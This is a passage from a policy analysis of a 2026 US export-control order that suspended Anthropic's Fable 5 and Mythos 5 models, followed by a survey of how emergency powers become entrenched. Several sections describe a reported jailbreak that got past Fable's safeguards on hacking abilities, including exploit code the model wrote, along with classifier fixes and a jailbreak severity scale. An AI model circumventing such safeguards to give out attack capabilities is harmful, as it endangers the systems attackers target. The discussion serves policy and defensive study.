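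Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m.

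The letter did not order a shutdown. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, wherever that person was, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone by about 10 p.m. Access then returned in stages:

| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small vetted group |
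| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | About 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable available again the next day.

### A licence requirement by private letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but this one covered every foreign person.

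Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using that ground against foreigners from every country.

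The harder legal question is whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. A foreign user sends a prompt to an American server and gets an answer, while the model stays on the server. For foreigners inside the United States, the department relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the rule applies, because users never see the model's weights or code. It compares the model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

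The department's past advice also counts against it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its export bureau issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and the industry has relied on them ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

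The government has two reasonable replies. First, rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training their own model on them, so access may give away more than it seems to. Anthropic has complained about such copying. Second, Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use attack software. His argument would support blocking dangerous answers more clearly than blocking all foreign use.

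No court has settled whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable to build and run its legal software and had employees in Canada, sued the government. It argued that the order went beyond every law that might support it, and that only Congress could authorise a power this important. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again.

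### Two accounts of the evidence

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, gave the government's side on 13 June, in an account summarised by Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the safeguards separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He also said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sacks considered it serious for any bypass to give access to a cyberweapon, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had wanted Mythos regulated as one. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

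The letter did not mention this reasoning. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the letter's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence might use or obtain the models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has disclosed no specific national-security finding.

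On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known. Before the release, according to the company, Anthropic, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

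Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two more weeks of testing, reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also disclosed, as the first statement had not, that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

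Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not a neutral reviewer. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

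Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagree about how much this would have helped an attacker who could also use other models. The answer affects *B* in the decision rule for thresholds, the net loss avoided if the danger is real. Withdrawing Fable prevented very little if GPT-5.5 offers the same help, however certain it is that the jailbreak works, but it might have prevented a great deal if the jailbreak was a first step towards everything Mythos can do.

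The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of what this jailbreak achieved, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. It is a much weaker guide to what attackers might have found next. Officials had reason to worry, since Anthropic itself thinks universal jailbreaks will probably be found eventually.

### A warning without a threshold

A reported jailbreak can be a good early indicator. The government learned of this one before any known harm, and most legal triggers for AI incidents could not have alerted it that early. But every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreaks, so the existence of one is little help in deciding whether to restrict a particular model.

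An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were below the level of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This was a sort of capability threshold, but the government had not published it, and it didn't specify how serious a jailbreak had to be.

No independent party had publicly confirmed Amazon's claim either. Amazon's warning is more credible because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, but less credible because it also competes with Anthropic. Independent confirmation would have removed the need to guess at Amazon's motives.

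Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, but it might score higher on the third because company officials had described it as relatively simple. The proposal didn't explain how to combine the scores or when a government should step in, so the two sides could still have disagreed about what to do.

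### The smaller restrictions available

The government could have left Mythos 5 available. Its vetted users already had it without some of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed in Fable, so the jailbreak gave them little that was new. The worry about foreign intelligence applied to Mythos too, but checking the customer list would have addressed it more directly.

Fable could also have stayed online with one capability disabled. It already diverted many security requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic could have diverted nearly all of them while it worked on a better filter. The eventual remedy was a milder version of this. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. However, it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Under Rasser's proposed ladder, a narrow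 jailbreak would have called for a patch and monitoring.

Officials did try something milder than the letter when they asked for a fix or a voluntary withdrawal. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks the evidence of a jailbreak was worthless but that Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway. Anthropic would have lost some business by pausing voluntarily, but Mythos might have stayed available to defenders. But nobody can train and test a new filter in 90 minutes, so if the Anthropic source described the deadline correctly, the offer to accept a fix meant little.

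The letter imposed a partial restriction, which became total because Anthropic couldn't carry out the partial version. A staged regime could avoid this by requiring operators to test each tier in advance. Even perfect nationality checks would have left gaps, though. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, notes that an American user could have forwarded Fable's answers to someone abroad.

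### Who was safer with the models offline?

Defenders lost a useful tool. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reported that the National Security Agency was using the latest Mythos model and lost access. According to press reports, the agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Meanwhile, attackers could still use other companies' models, and Chinese open-weight models were beginning to show similar hacking abilities.

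The withdrawal probably did less damage than it would have done later. Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Even so, Legion told the court that losing Fable was eroding its viability as a business. A year after release, the same order could also have disrupted hospitals and banks.

Whether withdrawing Fable made the public safer depends on what the jailbreak could have led to, which is unresolved. Withdrawing Mythos from vetted defenders is much harder to justify, because they lost a means of finding software flaws before criminals did, and the reported jailbreak was no reason to take it away.

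### A decision without outside review

An ordinary export licence application goes to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy for review. Kessler told the House committee that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The government could therefore restrict a product worldwide with less consultation than a single licence application requires.

The public learned the letter's wording only because Bloomberg published it. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick what standard of evidence he had applied, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. They wanted answers by 26 June,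 but their letter could not compel him to reply.

The February dispute made the June order harder to trust. Sacks and a White House official said the dispute had nothing to do with the order, but Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the Pentagon's measures "slim".

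The June order came from a different department, after a technical report from an outside company, so that ruling doesn't show that the order was also retaliation. The Pentagon case does show the value of review, because the government had to produce its evidence and a judge could examine it. The evidence for the June order hasn't been tested this way. Review can also be quick, as when the same court temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon measures in March, within weeks of their announcement.

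### How the restriction ended

The letter imposed the restrictions "until further notice" and set no conditions for lifting them. Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington within two days, but the talks were deadlocked by 16 June. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. Anthropic then worked with the government on the new classifier.

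On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls. *The Law of Stop* points out that this reopening was staged and depended on evidence, and that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect such reopenings. But the two sides worked out the conditions in private, so other developers could not have learned from the episode what they would have to do.

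The restriction ended after 18 days even though it had no sunset clause. Both sides had strong reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, security agencies wanted Mythos back, and a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. A restriction on a small developer with few political allies in Washington might have lasted much longer.

### What outlasted it

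When the controls ended, Anthropic committed to give government testers earlier and wider access to its most capable models and their safeguards, promptly report significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also committed to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years and supports regulation, so it might have agreed to much of this anyway. But it negotiated while the government was blocking its best models, and the published commitments have no end date.

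In late June two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The general release followed on 9 July.

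The request weakens the claim that the government singled out Anthropic. By OpenAI's figures, the largest GPT-5.6 model was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on a test of hacking skill, so officials had a similar reason for caution. They used a much milder method, which delayed general release by only 13 days. But the government took no action against GPT-5.5, even though Anthropic found that that model could reproduce the results of the jailbreak.

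OpenAI called its delay voluntary, but two weeks earlier it had seen what could happen to a company that refused. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government and expressly disclaimed any compulsory licensing. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they didn't follow that process. One person familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". An emergency power can therefore keep influencing companies after the government has lifted the only order it issued.

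### A better power or no power?

Rozenshtein thinks that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should write a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Rasser and Anthropic draw the same conclusion. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Under such a framework, developers would know the rules in advance, and a court would have a standard to apply. Mayer Brown suggests a quicker improvement that would not need a new law. The Commerce Department could publish the technical features that worry it, and the same control would then apply to every developer.

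The R Street Institute objects to the power itself. It warns that any administration could now use export controls against a company it found inconvenient, without having to show harm. It also expects foreign governments to respond by building or buying alternatives to American AI. The fear of abuse is reasonable, because in June officials acted against a company their colleagues were already fighting, on evidence they never published.

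William Reinsch, who once ran the US export control system, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that weak controls let dangerous technology reach rivals, while strict ones drive customers to foreign competitors, as happened with satellites and encryption. He also doubts that companies' technical fixes will last. He concludes that the United States does best by staying ahead, although he considers uncontrolled access to AI dangerous. His argument is a good reason to keep restrictions brief and narrow, but it is of little use to an official who has just received a credible warning.

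The Commerce Department already claims a power of this kind, and leaving the law unchanged would preserve that claim. Opponents of such a power therefore need a court or Congress to reject it. The Remote Access Security Act would instead strengthen the department's authority over remote access. Unless Congress also sets a standard of evidence, a deadline and a right to prompt review, the next similar order could be easier to defend in court but no better justified.

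## How emergency powers become entrenched

A government can end an emergency order and still keep the power to issue it. The June suspension ended after 18 days, but the government kept the legal theory behind it. This counts against premise 6, which is that officials give an emergency power back when the danger has passed.

Most of the evidence on this premise comes from states of emergency, in which a government gains powers that it lacks in normal times. Nine out of ten modern constitutions provide for them, according to Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*. Emergency powers outlast emergencies in four main ways:

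- The emergency has no end date, and nobody ends it.
- It has an end date, but a legislature or government renews it each time as a matter of routine.
- The emergency ends, but only after the legislature has copied its powers into ordinary law.
- The powers lapse, but the agencies and habits that grew up around them remain.

### Egypt, 1981 to 2012

Soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat on 6 October 1981, and Egypt declared a state of emergency the same day. It lasted until 31 May 2012. Under it, the authorities could detain people without charge, censor newspapers, ban meetings and send civilians to special courts that allowed no ordinary appeal.

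Each extension of Egypt's state of emergency had an end date, usually two or three years away, but a parliament dominated by the president's party routinely approved the next one. In 2005 President Hosni Mubarak promised to replace the emergency with an anti-terrorism law, but parliament renewed it in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The emergency lasted about 30 years and ended more than a year after mass protests forced Mubarak from office.

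Egypt's 2014 constitution limited an emergency to three months, with one renewal. From 2017 the government avoided the limit by letting each emergency lapse and soon declaring a new one. It stopped doing this in October 2021, and within about a week parliament had written some of the powers into anti-terrorism law.

### France, 2015 to 2017

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, when attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Parliament extended it six times in all. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency by six months.

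Police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant, most of them in the first few months. The government also put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a United Nations conference in Paris, although it didn't suspect them of terrorism.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new law wrote weaker versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still close places of worship, search homes and restrict suspects' movements. But a judge now had to authorise each search, and officials could no longer confine a suspect to a house, only to an area at least as large as a town. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them and then, in July 2021, made them permanent.

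Critics saw the new law as a permanent emergency under another name. Supporters could answer that the threat had lasted, and that parliament had responded properly by debating the powers and adding safeguards. Both are partly right. The law was an improvement on the emergency, but France would probably not have passed it if police and politicians had not spent two years getting used to stronger powers.

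### Weimar Germany's Article 48

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take "necessary measures" and suspend seven basic rights when public order was seriously disturbed or endangered. He had to inform parliament, the Reichstag, which could demand that he revoke the measures. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than 100 times. Many of these uses involved uprisings or the hyperinflation of 1923, and parliamentary government resumed afterwards.

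In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the government's budget plans. President Paul von Hindenburg imposed them by decree, and the Reichstag voted to revoke the decree. A separate article of the constitution let the president dissolve the Reichstag, so he dissolved it and issued a revised decree while there was no parliament to revoke it. At the election in September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats then tolerated further decrees, because they feared what another election would bring.

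| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 |

By 1932, a year before Hitler took office, governing by decree had become routine. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, along with protection against arbitrary arrest. The decree had no end date and stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was limited to four years, but a Reichstag made up almost entirely of Nazis renewed it in 1937 and 1939.

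Article 48 was only one cause of the Weimar Republic's collapse. The Depression had left Germany without a stable majority in parliament, and many of those in power no longer wanted one. But the president could both use the emergency power and dissolve parliament, which was supposed to check it, so the check was useless when it was most needed.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known general account of entrenchment in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government works like a ratchet, a wheel that turns easily one way but catches when turned back. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009) sets out the argument in five phases.

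1. In normal times, interest groups block one another's plans, so little changes. Meanwhile they prepare proposals for a better moment.
2. A crisis frightens the public, who demand that the government "do something" but rarely know what. Officials use plans they already have. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, was mostly a collection of measures the Justice Department had long wanted. Groups stop blocking one another so that each can get its own favourite measure, and the executive has the most influence over what passes.
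3. The enlarged government stays at about its new size while the crisis lasts.
4. When the crisis ends, government shrinks, but not all the way. Some agencies survive, perhaps under new names. Some laws remain, and courts treat rulings from the crisis as precedents.
5. Normal growth resumes from a higher level. People have also become used to a more active government, which makes the next expansion easier.

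Suppose a government of size 100 normally grows by 2% a year. A four-year war raises it to 180, and over the next two years it shrinks to 125. Without the war, it would have reached about 113 by then. The difference between 125 and 113 is a ratchet only if it lasts. If the two paths meet again 20 years later, the war's effect was long but temporary.

The examples in Higgs's *Government Growth* include New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, and Social Security, the American state pension system created during the Depression. Social Security is harder to interpret, because a programme may survive a crisis simply by being popular with voters. Higgs, a critic of big government, tended to count any such survival as a loss of liberty.

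Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, introduce a paper by Yonk and Stamm that extends Higgs's model to relations between the United States and China since the 1970s. Each country's interventions look like a crisis to the other, which then expands its own powers. Yonk and Stamm find that this makes a retreat less likely than in Higgs's original model. If they are right, emergency controls on AI could be especially hard to remove when either government justifies them by pointing to the other.

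Another paper in the same collection, by Coyne and Hall, applies the ratchet to nuclear weapons. It has to explain why the United States began reducing its arsenal in the mid-1960s, and it attributes the reduction to ideology. Higgs also uses ideology to help explain why government grows. If ideology can explain both growth and reduction, the explanation is hard to test unless somebody measures ideology separately.

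### Posner and Vermeule's objections

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are the ratchet's leading critics. They write mainly about civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they think courts should generally defer to the executive in an emergency. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) rejects the view that judges should enforce the constitution just as strictly in emergencies as in normal times. One argument for that view is that every emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger.

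Posner and Vermeule object that ratchet theories do not identify a mechanism that would let emergency powers grow but stop them from shrinking. A legislature that can grant a power can usually repeal it. They also argue that the theories make implausible assumptions about the people who agree to the powers. If everybody knows that emergency powers are never given up, a rational legislator should grant fewer of them.

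They also dispute the evidence. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power over the past century better than a series of emergencies does. Individual rights may have grown over the same period, which would be strange if each emergency permanently reduced them.

Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them, since some increase is probably right after a terrorist attack. *Emergencies and political change*, Posner and Vermeule's reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, adds that an emergency can free a country from political deadlock and make good reforms possible, so a lasting change is not necessarily bad.

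The objection about mechanism is weaker against Higgs than against the legal scholars whom Posner and Vermeule mainly had in mind, because Higgs does offer a mechanism. New agencies employ people and serve clients who will fight for them, while the benefits of abolishing an agency are spread thinly over everybody else. A law also stays in force unless a majority finds time on the agenda to repeal it. The objection about other causes is stronger, because we can learn little from the growth of government in general about what happened to any particular emergency power.

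### What would settle the argument

Data on government spending, which is the easiest thing to measure, only partly support the ratchet hypothesis. American federal spending since 1800 appears to have jumped permanently after the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. After adjustment for war-related spending and for the tendency of one year's budget to resemble the last, only the jumps after the First World War and the Depression remain.

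Spending is also a poor guide to powers that cost almost nothing to keep, such as a power to suspend an AI model. A better test would be to list every power a government gained in an emergency, check ten years later which had lapsed, survived unchanged, or survived with new safeguards, and compare them with similar powers in countries that had no emergency. If the powers survived equally often in both groups, Posner and Vermeule would be right that something else explains the trend. Higgs would be right if they survived mainly where there had been an emergency, and long after the original reason had gone.

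Individual cases give evidence both for and against entrenchment. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and kept them for more than six years after the war. It abolished them in 1952, but only after a motorist had refused to show his, independent judges had criticised the use of a wartime law in peacetime, and a new government had come to power.

### Does emergency rule weaken democracies?

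In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) ran what they describe as the first statistical test of whether democracies decline more often during states of emergency. They studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, gives the figure as 75%.

Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes an analysis of 54 cases of substantial democratic decline or collapse. The cases came from data collected by the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which asks more than 3,000 experts to assess how democratic countries are. The analysis combined these data with two sources on declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with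 an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86% of cases.

The main estimates are relative increases in risk. If a democracy without an emergency had a 2% chance of serious decline in a given year, a 59% increase would raise it to 3.2%, and a 75% increase to 3.5%. Most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The two versions cover the same number of countries and the same years but give different estimates, which suggests that the exact figure depends on choices in the analysis. Experts might also give a country a lower score partly because it has declared an emergency, which would build some of the link between emergencies and decline into the data.

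### Cause or selection?

A bigger problem is what researchers call selection. Governments choose when to declare an emergency, and a leader who already wants to weaken the courts has more reason to declare one. Democracy may therefore decline because of the leader rather than the emergency.

An invented example shows how large the effect of selection could be. Suppose there are 1,000 democratic governments, of which 200 are inclined to abuse power. Half of those 200 declare an emergency, and a quarter of the other 800 do. If emergencies do no harm, democracy declines at the same rate whether or not a government declares one, which in this example is 30% for the inclined governments and 5% for the rest.

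| | Inclined to abuse power | Not inclined | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Democracy then declines | 30 | 10 | 40 (13.3%) |
| Declare no emergency | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Democracy declines anyway | 30 | 30 | 60 (8.6%) |

Democratic decline is 56% more likely under an emergency, but emergencies may not be the cause. Researchers can control for a country's wealth, but they can't directly measure its leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney recognise this problem and compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an existing illness and may also make it worse.

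There is good evidence of selection in which states declare emergencies. During the pandemic, states of emergency were more common in weak democracies than in strong democracies or non-democracies, according to research reported by the science news service idw. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, a study of 147 constitutions, suggests that emergency powers can even cause the crises that activate them, by giving leaders a reason to invite such crises.

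Natural disasters partly avoid the selection problem, because governments don't cause earthquakes. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared after natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those declared over domestic events caused by people were. This counts against the idea that any emergency damages democracy, but it doesn't prove that selection explains the decline associated with the other emergencies, because an emergency declared after a flood usually gives a government less reason to arrest its opponents.

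Case studies can show what leaders did with emergency powers, but not how often this happens. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines Hungary, India, South Korea, Turkey and Venezuela. In Turkey, democratic decline began years before the failed coup of 2016 and the emergency that followed. Under emergency decrees, the government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000, by Lührmann and Rooney's count. It also held a referendum on a new presidential system while restricting political activity. The emergency ended in 2018, but the new constitution lets the president keep governing by decree.

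From 2015, Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán used successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The powers often had nothing to do with the crisis used to justify them. All five countries were chosen because their democracies had declined, so they can't show how many other countries came through an emergency unharmed, though the institute acknowledges that many did.

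Emergency powers probably speed up a democratic decline that is already under way. The evidence on whether they can start one in a healthy democracy is much weaker.

### Do emergency constitutions restrain governments?

Christian Bjørnskov, an economist, and Stefan Voigt, who studies the economics of law, have examined whether the wording of a constitution affects how governments use emergency powers. They distinguish how hard it is to declare an emergency from what a government gains by declaring one. Declaring an emergency is harder if several bodies must agree and the constitution allows only a few reasons. The government gains more if it can then suspend rights, censor the press or dissolve parliament.

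*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) reports that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Countries without constitutional emergency provisions declared emergencies more often than countries with them. Where declaring an emergency was easy, governments did so more often after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. This suggests that a strict procedure may not be enough, because it seems to reduce emergencies over events such as floods rather than political emergencies, which governments more often abuse.

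Bjørnskov and colleagues, including Mahdi Khesali, classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or 13%, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency without authority, broke the rules during it, or kept it going beyond the legal limit. Unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocratic governments. Among 97 emergencies over domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely where the constitution listed more reasons for declaring an emergency.

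In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that, surprisingly, unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. One possible explanation is that autocrats have fewer legal limits to break. Permissive emergency provisions also raised the risk. A country with good courts can therefore still break its own rules when a danger is new and frightening, as an AI emergency might be.

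Emergency powers may not work well. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries and found that states of emergency led to substantially more repression, and that countries already under one were more likely to suffer further attacks. Selection is a problem here, since governments presumably declare emergencies where they expect more attacks.

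Across 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters of similar size killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. But this was true whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so something else about those countries may have caused the extra deaths.

### Conditions that favour entrenchment

The first thing Egypt and France have in common is a threat with no clear end. Everyone can see when a flood has receded, but nobody can tell which terrorist attack was the last, and an official who says the danger has passed may be proved wrong the same night, as Hollande was. Many legal systems make this worse. *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in which constitutions set out who can declare an emergency, when and how, but give too little guidance on how it should end. It finds that in the United States, controls on emergencies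 have turned into routine renewal by the president, despite a 1976 law meant to prevent this.

Entrenchment is also more likely when the same body declares the emergency and uses the power. Hindenburg decided whether order was in danger, issued the decrees and dismissed the parliament that objected. The AI Kill Switch Act has a much milder version of this fault, since a court could review an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security would both declare the incident and decide when to lift the order, and would rarely have a reason to conclude that the order had been a mistake.

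Secrecy makes emergency powers harder to end. Judges and legislators can't easily challenge evidence they haven't seen, and the public doesn't notice the loss of a freedom if it never learns who lost it. Governments have a reason to keep the evidence for AI restrictions secret, because details of a dangerous capability could help attackers. The evidence for the June order is still unpublished.

Some groups also gain from renewal, including security agencies with bigger budgets, officials with more influence, and companies whose competitors are restricted. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways in which terrorism might damage democracy, and tentatively concludes that a growing security apparatus and populist politics matter more than emergency powers themselves. For AI, the equivalent would be an office whose staff and budget depend on having models to restrict. Approved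 users can also benefit. If 100 organisations may use a powerful model and their competitors may not, the 100 have little reason to ask for wider access.

Emergency powers are easier to entrench where courts and legislatures are weak. Peltz found abuse less likely where there was an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government. Even strong institutions are at a disadvantage with AI, because few judges or legislators can assess a claim about what a model might do. They may defer to the agency because they have no one else to ask.

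### A danger that does not end

AI meets the first condition unusually well. If an AI emergency lasts as long as the danger, it might never end, because a dangerous capability doesn't go away once a developer has discovered it. The method of producing it spreads, later models usually have it too, and copies of an open-weight model can last indefinitely.

But the case for emergency powers also depends on urgency. According to premise 1, they are necessary because harm can happen faster than ordinary lawmaking can respond, and that reason weakens once lawmakers have had time to act. A permanent danger may well need permanent rules, as aviation and nuclear power do, but a legislature can debate those rules, pass them openly and let courts review them. An emergency power should last only as long as this takes. On this view, France was right to move from an emergency to a statute, though it took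 nearly two years, and the question is whether the statute itself was good.

A restriction can also come to do more harm than it prevents, even if the restricted model remains just as capable. Suppose that withdrawing a model skilled at hacking does 10 units of harm a month to its users. In the first month it prevents 50 units, because attackers have nothing as good. Each month competitors' models improve and defenders repair more of their software, so the harm it prevents falls by a fifth. The restriction prevents about 10.5 units in the eighth month and about 8.4 in the ninth, which is less than the harm it does.

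At each renewal, it is better to ask how much harm the restriction still prevents, given what attackers can get elsewhere and how well defenders can protect themselves. Those conditions can change even when the model doesn't, and an official who asks only whether the model is still dangerous would miss the change and renew the restriction forever.

### Leverage over a company

The June order may have made OpenAI more willing to limit GPT-5.6. As a rough illustration of how strong such leverage could be, suppose a developer earns $50 million a day from a model. An 18-day suspension would cost it $900 million. If it thinks refusing an official's request would raise the chance of such a suspension by ten percentage points, it should be willing to give up as much as $90 million to satisfy the official.

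The request need not concern safety. An official might want cheaper government contracts, fewer limits on military use, or a chatbot that is more favorable to the president. A court would have no order to review, and the company would have good reason to call its decision voluntary. Vague powers increase this leverage because a company that can't tell when an order would be lawful has to take every hint seriously. Short-term orders that need frequent renewal usually protect against entrenchment, but they can add to the leverage if the same official decides on each renewal and doesn't have to give reasons.

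Egypt's government used its powers constantly, but entrenchment of this kind might not appear in any count of emergency orders.

### Restrictions that end too early

It is at least as reasonable to worry that emergency restrictions on AI will end too soon as that they will become entrenched. Most people detained under Egypt's emergency law had little political influence, whereas a leading AI developer has lobbyists, rich investors and customers in every government department, and it loses money every day that a restriction lasts. The people the restriction protects may not know it exists.

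Financial rules written after a crash don't always survive the next boom. Congress loosened its post-crisis rules for banks like Silicon Valley Bank five years before that bank failed. *The Political Economy of Financial Crises* argues that policymakers shape financial rules in favour of politically influential groups, and that politics also leads to late interventions and selective support in a crisis. AI developers could press for similar relief after a quiet year and plausibly argue that the restriction had proved unnecessary, though the quiet year might equally show that it was working.

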